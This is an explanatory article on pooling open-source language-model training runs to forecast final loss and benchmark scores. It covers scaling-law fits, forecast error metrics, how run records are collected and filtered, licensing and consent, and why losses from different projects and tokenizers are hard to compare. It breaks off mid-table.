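# Pooled open-source training runs as data for forecasting model performance

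## What a training run records and how a forecast is scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a big model costs so much that a developer may get only one attempt, and the result becomes clear only near the end. Researchers therefore try to use finished runs to forecast results. Open projects publish the settings of each run, its error during training, saved copies of the model and its test scores. A pool is a dataset that combines these records from several independent projects. Forecasters use pools to predict how a planned, unfinished or larger run will turn out, and how good a model a given amount of computation can produce.

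### One run from start to finish

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from the first step until it finishes or someone stops it. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, published a retrospective on its first 8-billion-parameter run, including the mistakes.

The run's configuration is the list of its recorded settings. Marin used the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Marin adjusted them with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, peaked at 0.001, and each step processed a batch of about 4 million tokens. Filtered web text made up 92.6% of the data, and the rest was code and mathematics.

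Most of these settings changed during the run. After about 2.7 trillion tokens, the team moved to different hardware, tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate to 0.0017. The team changed the data mixture when the original source ran low. The learning rate went down, up and down again, and the run ended at 12.75 trillion tokens. A forecaster who enters only one learning rate and one batch size in a spreadsheet would therefore describe the run inaccurately.

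Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs. The usual estimate, which *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Marin's 8B run, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. The estimate is approximate. For Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, it gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the model card lists 3 × 10²⁰.

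During training, the software logs the loss, usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8, while a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token. Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and validation loss, which forecasters generally prefer, is measured on text held out of training.

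The shape of the loss curve depends on the learning-rate schedule. After Marin's team lengthened the phases in which the learning rate decays, the training loss and the loss on a validation set of web text dropped noticeably during those phases, though the loss on some other validation sets rose. A loss measured halfway through a long run, before any decay, is therefore usually higher than the final loss of a finished run half as long. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) compares losses before and after decay across a large set of runs and finds that the drop varies with model size, data size, learning rate and batch size, so a constant correction cannot account for the difference.

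A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, which outsiders can use to measure things the original team never logged. Marin kept one every 20,000 steps, or every 84 billion tokens at the original batch size and every 336 billion at the final one. Other projects save more often at the start, when the model changes fastest. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints of the open Pythia models from step 0, step 1 and each doubling up to step 512, then at wider intervals up to step 143,000.

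The last items recorded are benchmark scores, the results on standard sets of test questions. After 4.78 trillion tokens, and before any post-training such as instruction tuning, Marin's model answered 65.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 50.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The MMLU score was higher than that of Olmo 2 7B, a comparable open model. But the loss on the web-text validation set rose sharply over the last trillion tokens, while the learning rate was decaying and after the data mixture had changed. The Marin team suspects a difference in text formatting. Anyone forecasting this run's "performance" would have needed to specify which number they meant.

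### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or another score, from model size, data size or compute. Researchers usually fit one to a single model family, which Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, define as models with the same architecture and training data that differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 and trained a model called Chinchilla according to their results:

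L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and many researchers read it as the unpredictability of the text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Fitting the law means finding the five constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses.

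Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from a plot in the original paper. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, these constants give:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/1,350 + 2085.43/5,863 = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

Doubling the data to 40 billion tokens shrinks the last term to 0.276 and the loss to 2.45, an improvement of about 3%.

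The prediction varies less than the constants used to compute it. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value, because a larger B with a larger β produces nearly the same curve over the sizes in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same reconstructed runs and got B = 2143.62 and slightly different values for the other constants, but the prediction for the example is still 2.53.

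Constants fitted to one kind of text do not apply to another. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the formula to 117 runs on programming code and found E = 0.2193. For the same 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that fit predicts a loss of 0.31. The gap reflects the different text, not a difference in model quality.

### Why forecasters use other people's runs

Fitting a law properly takes many runs, because each loss should reflect the model's size and data rather than a badly chosen learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each pairing of model size and token budget, they ran a sweep (a set of runs that differ only in the settings under test) of at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The decay phases took 78.6% of their compute.

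Even so, their runs cover only one dataset, one optimizer and one style of architecture. In the OpenEuroLLM runs, the best learning rate falls with model size to the power 0.417, but Ajroldi and colleagues list two earlier studies that put the exponent at 0.36 and 0.713. Someone planning a run on different data has little basis for choosing among the three.

A pool of runs can cover more training choices than any single project does. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, combined 2,581 runs from StepLaw, which varied learning rate and batch size and held the other hyperparameters fixed, with 2,549 from a Marin project that compared optimizers. StepLaw's runs alone provide no information about the effect of changing the optimizer. However, the two projects also differ in ways that the configuration doesn't record, such as how each prepared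 its data. Zhang and colleagues gave their predictor a label for the source project to account for such differences, but this helps only for projects already in the pool.

### Four forecasting tasks

The forecaster predicts one number, the final loss of a planned run, using only the run's configuration. A typical input in the data of Zhang and colleagues is a 268-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.000977 and a batch size of 960.

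A forecaster can also predict the rest of a run that has already started, using the beginning of its curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task called TEA LEAVES. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, its configuration, a description and excerpts of code, then predicts the logged metric at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned budget.

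A forecast can target **the benchmark score attainable at a given compute**, meaning the best scores that models reach at that compute rather than the average. Accuracy can be harder to extrapolate than loss because it may stay flat over a wide range of compute. In Marin's Delphi series, accuracy on the harder benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even though the probabilities that the models assign to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first and converts them to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

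A forecast can target the effect of changing one setting, which is the difference between two runs that are otherwise alike. The Chinchilla formula is useful for this only if the setting is model size or data size, because otherwise it predicts the same loss for both runs. Small differences are also hard to detect. According to Choshen and colleagues, removing duplicate text from Pythia's training data lowered the loss by roughly 5%, while models that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can differ by up to 3.5%.

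### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the forecast and recorded values. One run in TEA LEAVES trained a tiny Marin model for 1,058 steps. Its loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 over the first fifth of training and ended at 5.14. Claude Opus 5, one of the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested as forecasters, predicted a final loss of 4.98, an absolute error of 0.16. It did better at the earlier points, and its mean absolute error over all eight points was 0.045.

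Absolute relative error is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded loss, divided by the recorded loss. For the end of that run, it is 0.16/5.14, or 3.1%. Choshen and colleagues use this measure to compare model families with different levels of loss, and average it over several late checkpoints to reduce the effect of any single fluctuation. They estimate that the best error one can typically expect is about 4%, which is close to the variation between seeds and to the smallest improvements that developers have acted on.

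A small relative error in predicted loss can be a much larger share of the loss that scaling can remove. In the worked Chinchilla example, the predicted loss is 2.53, of which 1.82 is E, the part that no amount of training removes. A 3% error in that prediction is 0.076, which is about the improvement from doubling the data and more than a tenth of the 0.71 that a bigger model or more data could still eliminate.

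Neither measure shows whether the forecast is better than the obvious alternative, which for a run in progress is to repeat the last observed value. On the small Marin run, repeating the last value gives a mean absolute error of 1.24, and the forecast's error is 0.045, so the error ratio is 0.045/1.24, or 0.036. The skill score is one minus this ratio, or 0.96. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and a negative score means it is worse.

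To score several runs together, Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios. They illustrate it with two runs:

| | Forecast error | Error of repeating the last value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Run B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

The geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. Adding up the errors instead gives 0.35 for the forecaster and 0.40 for repeating the last number, a reduction of only 12.5%. With the geometric mean, a halved error and a doubled one cancel out, and a run with large loss values doesn't dominate the score. But it can also hide failures. The skill here is 0.39 even though the forecaster did worse on run B than repeating the last number would have.

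### Inside and outside the range of past runs

A forecast is easier when the pool contains runs similar to the target. Two papers tested forecasts on the 245 runs in the reconstructed Chinchilla data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* held out a random fifth of the runs, so most of the held-out runs were close in size to runs used for fitting. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted only the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a more flexible curved surface.

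Beyond the range of the fitted runs, there are no nearby runs to correct a formula that has the wrong shape. The original unrounded constants of Hoffmann and colleagues and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but at 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens they predict 1.79 and 1.88, respectively. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the Chinchilla formula described the full dataset well, but that its forecasts got worse as the compute gap between fitted and held-out runs grew.

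A run can fall outside the range of the runs used to fit a formula in several ways. *Skaling* (2026) separately tests larger models, larger data budgets, and runs well beyond the fitted range in both. When formulas fitted to OpenEuroLLM models of up to 983 million parameters were used to forecast a model of 1.7 billion, the Chinchilla form had a typical error of 0.0174, against 0.0056 for the Skaling law, which lets the effects of model size and data size interact.

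Long extrapolations can succeed when the recipe stays fixed. Marin registered a forecast in advance for its largest Delphi run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and came within 0.2% of the final loss using 300 times less compute than the run itself. But this is only one run, and Marin designed the series it belongs to for extrapolation. Unrelated projects in a pool don't share a fixed recipe, and a run of ordinary size is still out of range if its architecture or dataset is new. Zhang and colleagues expect their predictor to fail in such cases until someone trains it further on runs of the new kind.

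## How public runs are collected into one dataset

There is no standard place or format for publishing a training run. Some projects send every measurement to a public website during the run, some upload a finished model with a small log, and some release only a loss curve in a paper. To pool runs, a researcher has to find them, convert several formats into one, discard unusable records, and identify runs that are copies of each other or closely related. The last step usually removes more runs than one would guess from the reported total.

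### Where the records come from

Experiment trackers are the most detailed source. They are web services that receive a run's settings and measurements from the training software as the run proceeds. Marin and StepLaw keep public projects on a tracker called Weights & Biases, and Zhang and colleagues took all their runs from these two projects. The Marin project covers models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 193 billion tokens. StepLaw covers models with 215 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 56 billion tokens. Trackers also contain runs that crashed or went badly, which papers tend to leave out.

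A download from a tracker may still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues' collection software for TEA LEAVES requested sampled histories, which contain at most 3,000 rows. For a Marin run of 29,329 steps, it received about one step in ten. Of the 150 fine-tuning runs (which train an existing model further) in their test set, 122 reached that limit. Sampling does little harm to a smooth loss curve, but it can miss a brief spike between two sampled steps.

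The Hugging Face Hub, a website where people share models, is a much broader source. Many repositories there include a trainer-state file, a log that the training software saves with the model. Zhao and colleagues started from a listing of 47,929 models and removed compressed copies, format conversions and bulk uploads. They found trainer-state files in 14,370 of the remaining openly accessible repositories, and downloaded and parsed 4,503 of them. The logs often contain few data points. One run in their community test set has 62 points for 625 steps, and the median run in that set has 308.

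They also used 1,516 logs, with 1,476 distinct run IDs, from the archive of a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Speedrun logs are useful for studying changes to training code because contestants keep modifying the same program, but they cover a very narrow range of models.

With released checkpoint suites such as Pythia and OLMo, a collector can measure every saved model on the same text. This takes computation, and it can't recover a setting that the project didn't publish.

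When developers have released neither logs nor weights, researchers can still read the losses off a figure or ask the developers for them. Choshen and colleagues did both. Data read off a figure can be good enough for fitting a formula, as the reconstructed Chinchilla data show, but a figure usually gives a loss for each model size and data size and little about the other settings. If the losses come from private correspondence, nobody else can check them against a public log.

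### The 485-model collection

Choshen and colleagues assembled an early large dataset from these sources. It covers 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families, with loss or perplexity (a transformation of loss) recorded at a total of 1.9 million training steps, or about 3,900 per model on average. They concentrated on families whose largest member has more than 3 billion parameters. The dataset includes Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Bloom, Amber and K2, as well as the closed models GPT-3 and Gopher. It also includes some architectures other than the standard transformer, such as Mamba.

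Each model in the dataset has a unique name, a type such as "llama", an architecture class, a parameter count, a token count and a seed. Choshen and colleagues added whatever losses and benchmark scores the developers had reported during training, with the number of tokens at each measurement. They also stored the compute, the number of passes over the training data, and links to the data sources and any matching checkpoints.

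Their list of fields doesn't include the learning rate, the batch size or the optimizer. They didn't need these to fit scaling laws across many families, since a Chinchilla-type law uses only model size, data size and loss. But these fields can't be used to predict the effect of a different learning rate. The StepLaw and Marin logs cover a much narrower range of model sizes but are much better for that question.

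The figure of 485 comes from the 2025 conference version of the paper. The repository is open to contributions, and Choshen and colleagues planned to extend it as developers released more models, so it may have grown since then.

### From 17,805 records to 1,463 runs

Zhao and colleagues published the steps they used to turn collected records into a pool for training predictors. They had chosen the test runs first, so several of the steps exclude runs related to them from the pool.

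| Step | What it removes | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | | | 17,805 records |
| Eligibility | Records that don't fit the protocol for their source | 11,025 | 6,780 records |
| Test isolation | Test runs and runs that share part of their history | 228 | 6,552 records |
| Family isolation | Runs from the same sweeps as test runs, in one source | 1,654 | 4,898 records |
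| Curve quality | Curves that fail the quality thresholds | 1,874 | 3,024 records |
| History and replicates | Duplicate histories and surplus repeats of a setting | 1,189 | 1,835 records |
| Relaxed pool | Repeated IDs | 42 | 1,793 IDs |
| Strict pool | Further relatives of test runs, across sources | 330 | 1,463 IDs |

The eligibility step removes by far the most records, but a record that passes may still not be ready for forecasting. Only 5,707 of the 6,780 eligible records have a known planned length, which is needed to tell whether a run had reached 20% or 60% of its budget.

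If someone stops a run and resumes it, or starts two runs from the same checkpoint, the resulting records share part of their training. To keep the test set isolated, Zhao and colleagues treat all runs connected in this way as one lineage and keep the whole lineage on one side of the split.

The next filter deals with sweeps, whose runs can be nearly identical even if they share no training steps. Zhao and colleagues identify sweeps mostly by run name. They strip the random suffix and replace each number with a placeholder, so that `lr0p4` becomes `lr#p#` and runs that differ only in learning rate end up with the same name. Runs with the same resulting name form a sweep family. Where a source gives only tracker identifiers, they group runs by the settings that a sweep normally keeps fixed. If any member of a family is in the test set, they remove the other members from the pool, because a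 predictor that has seen them can score well by interpolating between neighbors. This filter removed 1,654 records, 82% of those that a predictor like the one by Zhang and colleagues would otherwise have trained on.

A method based on names depends on how consistently people name their runs. When Zhao and colleagues later built larger pools, 22 runs related to test runs ended up in two of them. They could see the connection only after collecting more records, which linked the 22 runs to the test set through a chain of sweep families.

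The benchmark's quality filter requires each log to have enough points before and after the 20% mark to calculate every value the forecaster takes as input or predicts, which favors projects that log often. Of the 3,024 records that passed the pool's own thresholds, Zhao and colleagues marked 2,055 as suitable for forecasting and kept the other 969 for tasks such as matching a finished curve to its settings.

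They then removed duplicates by comparing hashes of the histories (short codes that are the same for identical data), and limited how many runs could differ only in their seed, with the benchmark allowing at most two per setting. The count drops from 1,835 to 1,793 because it switches from records to distinct run IDs. Applying family isolation across all sources gives the strict pool of 1,463 runs, of which 1,105 are suitable for forecasting.

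None of these numbers is a count of independent experiments. The 17,805 records at the top of the table have only 16,650 distinct IDs. The separate tracker index has 19,650 entries, but some are failed lookups and others have settings but no curve. The rows further down exclude duplicates, but two runs with different IDs can still come from the same sweep and so share a dataset, a codebase and most of their settings.

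The fine-tuning test set has 150 runs but only 60 lineages. One hundred of the runs come from a single Marin sweep, in which the team fine-tuned ten small models from ten checkpoints each. These runs help show the effect of the starting checkpoint, but because they all use the same recipe, they provide only about as much evidence about the effect of the fine-tuning data as one run would. Zhao and colleagues partly account for this by resampling whole lineages when they compute confidence intervals for the pretraining and fine-tuning results.

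The pool is also not very varied for its size. Marin supplies two thirds of the pretraining and fine-tuning test runs, and the rest come from DCLM, OLMoE and Open-R1. The strict pool has no runs from those three. Zhao and colleagues used 578 runs from the strict pool for their first trained predictor and added 340 from the Hugging Face Hub.

### Which failed runs to drop

Zhang and colleagues had a simpler collection problem because they used only two sources and their main target was the final loss. They applied three exclusion rules to the tracker logs.

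The first rule removes unfinished runs, including those that stopped by accident. The second removes diverged runs, whose final loss is above 4 or more than 0.3 above that of the best run with the same model size and data size. The third removes unstable runs, in which the average slope of the loss exceeds 0.001 over any window covering 5% of the training steps.

The 0.3 margin is wide compared with the 0.08 drop in loss from doubling the training data in the worked Chinchilla example, so many badly tuned runs pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues want to keep these runs because a predictor can't learn the effect of a poor learning rate if every run in the pool used a good one. The margin is relative to the other runs in a group, so adding one excellent run can push others over the limit. The same run may therefore count as diverged in one pool and merely poor in another.

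The other two thresholds would need adjusting for other data. A loss of 4 is a sign of trouble for these models on ordinary web text. But on programming code, a fitted law predicted a loss of 0.31 for a 1-billion-parameter model, so a run could fail completely and still stay below 4. If the slope is the rise in loss per step, the stability rule is also much stricter for short runs. It allows the loss to rise by 0.5 over 5% of a 10,000-step run, and by 5 over the same share of a 100,000-step run.

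These rules are reasonable for predicting the final loss of a successful run. But a pool built with them can't be used to estimate how often runs fail, and its average outcome is better than that of the original logs. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept a separate index of 358 failed runs to test whether a forecaster could predict a failure.

### Provenance, licenses and consent

A log that anyone can download may not be free for anyone to republish. Zhao and colleagues recorded the source and run identifier of every run in their evaluation sets, and hashed the released files so that later changes can be detected. These records show where a curve came from, but not who holds rights in it or what those people have agreed to.

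Zhao and colleagues didn't check the license of each run. They recorded only the speedrun archive's MIT license, which permits reuse. Tracker and Hugging Face runs came without a license field, and the team used them under the terms on which their owners had made them public. They were more cautious with another dataset in the same paper, the progress curves of AI research agents, and are withholding the forecasting questions derived from sources that state no license.

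They checked consent for only one of the four test sets, the one for reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good outputs. Before seeing any forecasting results, they sorted the runs by owner. They accepted runs from institutional accounts and from the official logs of published papers or software frameworks. They also accepted runs from named researchers with a verifiable affiliation if the runs had an associated paper or official repository. They excluded all other runs, including those from individual or anonymous accounts, because redistributing them required the owner's consent. The check removed 5 runs and 26 pairs of runs from an earlier candidate list. Of the 150 runs in the final set, 138 belong to the institutional group and 12 to named researchers.

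The community test set did not go through this check, although the check would matter most there. The set has 232 runs by 184 authors, and individuals own 75 of its 92 reinforcement-learning runs. Most of those 75 would have required the owner's consent under the rule for the other set. Zhao and colleagues report community results only in aggregate and don't name the authors, which protects people from being singled out but does not replace their consent.

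### What a reusable record contains

For a run to be useful in someone else's pool, its log must include the full settings with their units, the planned length, a dense curve with an exact definition of the metric, and the code version. It must also identify the data and tokenizer and record how the run relates to other runs. Few public logs have all of this. Zhao and colleagues print one complete record, for the 1,058-step Marin run whose forecast served as an example of scoring. The run belongs to a collection of mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components.

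| Part of the record | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 layer, width 512, 8 attention heads | Parameter count, vocabulary size, number of experts |
| Length | 1,058 planned steps, 64 sequences per step, up to 8,192 tokens per sequence | Total tokens, as a field of its own |
| Optimization | Learning rate 0.00286, warmup 0.01, weight decay 0.1 | Name of the optimizer, shape of the learning-rate decay |
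| Metric | Training loss, logged at every step | Exact version of the objective |
| Data | A general description of the task | Data mixture and tokenizer |
| Code | An excerpt from the project's public code | The version that this run used |
| Randomness | Seed 0 | |

The missing token count can be estimated by multiplying steps, sequences per step and sequence length, which gives about 555 million, assuming full sequences. The parameter count is harder to fill in, and the Chinchilla formula can't be applied without it. According to a warning in the record, the training loss may include penalty terms in addition to the prediction error, so it may not be comparable with losses from other sources.

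The most useful feature of this record is a list called "known unknowns": the data mixture and tokenizer aren't linked to the run, and the code excerpt isn't tied to the version that ran. Under an accompanying rule, the forecaster must treat missing information as unknown, not as zero. This matters because a blank in the weight-decay column could mean either that the team turned weight decay off or that nobody logged it.

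Gaps in this record are common. TEA LEAVES names the training data for only 16 of its 150 pretraining runs. The shape of the learning-rate schedule is missing for all 300 pretraining and fine-tuning test runs, though the schedule has a large effect on the final loss. Zhao and colleagues tried to apply the predictor released by Zhang and colleagues, which needs eight numeric inputs, but only 16 of the 300 runs had all eight.

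The same field can also mean different things in different projects. Zhang and colleagues print two example records with a field called "hidden dim". In the Marin example, a 32-layer model with 134 million parameters, it is 512, which fits the model's width. In the StepLaw example, an 8-layer model with 268 million parameters, it is 9,552, which is almost certainly the width of the feed-forward block in each layer. A model width of 9,552 would require about 365 million parameters for the attention matrices in a single layer, more than the whole model has. With a model width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 9,552, the total comes out at 268 million.

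The batch size in the StepLaw example is also doubtful. Dividing 25 billion tokens by the listed 127,155 steps gives about 196,600 tokens per step. If each batch had 960 sequences, as listed, each sequence would be about 205 tokens long, which is unusual. A batch of 96 sequences of 2,048 tokens would match almost exactly. The printed example may contain an error that isn't in the dataset, but a field for sequence length would have settled the question.

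Even a complete list of settings is sometimes not enough to tell which run produced which curve. Zhao and colleagues asked language models to match pairs of speedrun curves to runs that differed in how the programmer had implemented an optimizer or schedule. Given only the settings, every model performed at chance. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% right when it was also given the differences between the two training scripts.

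A collector who fills in missing values later has to record when each value became known. The community runs often had no stated schedule, so Zhao and colleagues inferred the peak learning rate, warmup and schedule shape from the complete learning-rate log. For 118 of the 232 runs, the first 20% of the log would have given a different schedule label. The forecasters in that test therefore had some information from the part of the run they were supposed to predict.

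## Why losses and scores from different projects are hard to compare

The pool that Zhang and colleagues built has one field for final loss, but that field holds a different quantity for each of its two sources, so their losses aren't directly comparable. For the Marin runs, it is the model's loss on the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. For the StepLaw runs, it is a smoothed training loss, measured on StepLaw's own training text.

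### One field with two kinds of loss

Zhang and colleagues avoided the raw training loss because it jumps around from step to step. For StepLaw, they used exponential smoothing with a coefficient of 0.99, which makes each new value 99% of the previous smoothed value plus 1% of the latest loss. The smoothed loss lags the raw loss by about 99 logged values on average. This lag hardly matters at the end of a run with 100,000 logged values, but it makes the final loss look too high in a run with only 1,000 values whose loss is still falling.

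Training loss is a reasonable substitute for validation loss if the model sees each text only once, because the software computes the loss on a batch before the model learns from it. If a run repeats its data, the training loss can keep falling because the model is memorizing. The training loss may also include penalty terms, as in the Marin mixture-of-experts record. Even without repeated data or penalty terms, training loss depends on the training text, and some text is much easier to predict than other text.

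To make the two sources compatible, Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each, using only the run with the lowest loss for every combination of model size and data size. This formula gives a baseline loss for each source. Their predictor then learned only the residual, which is a run's loss minus its source's baseline. One StepLaw run, for example, has a residual of 0.0235, so its final loss was slightly worse than the baseline for its size. The source label is then needed only for differences that the baseline doesn't capture.

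Subtracting each project's baseline removes differences between the two kinds of loss in level and in how fast they fall with scale, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the projects. Suppose StepLaw had filtered its data badly and this raised all its losses by 0.1. Its baseline would also be 0.1 higher, the residuals would be the same, and nothing in the pool would show that the data was worse. The source label has the same weakness, because it stands for the text, the tokenizer, the codebase and the kind of loss all at once. A project outside the pool has no baseline until some of its runs have finished.

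### Loss per token and bits per byte

Two projects can measure loss on the same text and still get incomparable numbers if their tokenizers differ. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. The usual solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

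bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

The division by ln 2 converts nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms, into bits. Here is the calculation for two imaginary models on the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 220 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Total loss, in nats | 650 | 616 |
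| Total loss, in bits | 938 | 889 |
| Bits per byte | 0.938 | 0.889 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better. If both models had a loss of 2.60 per token, B would need 12% fewer bits than A to encode the text. Converting loss per token to bits per byte requires the token and byte counts of the validation text, which a forecaster can't work out from a log that doesn't identify the tokenizer.

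Some projects use the same name for different quantities. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models that differ in their tokenizers, describes bits per byte as the loss divided by the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. If model A has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and model B has one of 128,256, that formula gives 0.240 and 0.238, so the 5% gap between the models almost disappears. Anyone who pools columns called "bits per byte" without checking their definitions could mix the two quantities.

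Even the correct formula doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits to encode but the text needs fewer tokens, and these effects don't cancel. Untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi text and about 117,000 on Russian text. The scores of untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

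Untrained models can score differently because their tokenizers are built from data. If common words are single tokens, even a model that guesses tokens at random produces common words fairly often. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can rate all untrained models equally while also giving its best score only to the true distribution of text and giving equal scores to models that make the same predictions. These requirements conflict because untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions.

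Differences in bits per byte between untrained models don't show how much of the difference will remain after training. With tokenizer B and a vocabulary of 128,256, an untrained model would score 3.73 bits per byte, far above the trained model's 0.889. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 trained models that had the same 24-layer network and training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming benchmarks, and +0.02 for a grammar test. If bits per byte predicted benchmark scores well, these correlations would be strongly negative. Some of this weakness is noise, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. When two projects use different tokenizers, a small difference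 in bits per byte is therefore poor evidence about which model will do better on a benchmark.

### Translating one loss into another

Instead of changing the units, a forecaster can learn how a loss on one dataset relates to a loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, using the same training code throughout. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data, and found that the two losses follow a shifted power law:

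L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the paired models, each on its own dataset. E₀ and E₁ correspond to E in the Chinchilla formula and come from a separate scaling law for each dataset, so only K and κ remain to be fitted. The curves also held for 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. With eight runs on a new dataset, this method produced a substantially better scaling law than fitting those eight runs alone.

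Between pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. If K is 0.55 and κ is 1, an improvement of 0.10 on the first dataset corresponds to only 0.055 on the second. In the pool of Zhang and colleagues, a separate baseline for each source corrects for the effects of model size and data size, but a similar difference in scale may make the penalty for a bad learning rate larger in one source's units than in the other's. The predictor has to learn this difference from the source label.

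A similar formula relates the losses of a single model on two texts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when a model trained on English web text is tested on code, further drops in web-text loss eventually lower the loss on code very little. A forecaster who has only C4 losses can use such a formula to estimate another loss, but must first fit it to models for which both losses were measured.

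The method would be most useful in a pool if one curve fitted runs from many projects. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), using more than 6,000 checkpoints and changing one part of the training setup at a time. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a dataset called the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made little or no difference, as did switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture. Projects that train on the same data can therefore often use the same curve, but each new dataset needs its own curve.

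Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the tokenizer had only minor effects, which seems to conflict with the weak correlations across 85 tokenizers. But they compared only a few tokenizers, over a wide range of losses that came mostly from differences in scale and training length. In the set of 85, the network and documents were fixed, so the only differences were small ones caused by the tokenizers. Some public models with a different tokenizer were an exception to their finding and fell clearly off the curve. They suspect that the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this.

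If a project has released checkpoints, a forecaster can ignore the logged losses and measure new ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran every checkpoint in their study on the same sample of web text and saved the probability of each token. To compare models with different tokenizers, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each word, using spaces as word boundaries. For example, if a model splits a word into three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.09. This can be compared directly with the probability from a model that treats the word as a single token.

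This holds both the text and the unit constant, and it preserves differences between words that an average loss would hide. But it doesn't suit Chinese or other languages written without spaces, and it can't be applied to a run if only the loss curve survives. It also doesn't correct for training data, so a model trained on web text similar to the sample will still have an advantage.

### Parameters with and without embeddings

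The inputs of a scaling law also vary between projects. Some projects leave the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. Zhang and colleagues exclude it, while the Chinchilla formula uses the total. One of their examples is a Marin model with 134 million parameters and a width of 512. At that width, an embedding table for the Llama 3 vocabulary would add 66 million parameters, or about half as many again.

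The share of parameters in the embedding table shrinks as models grow, so the choice changes the slope of a fitted law. Take two standard transformers with a vocabulary of 50,257, using the usual approximation of 12 × layers × width² for the rest of the network:

| | 8 layers, width 512 | 32 layers, width 4,096 | Ratio |
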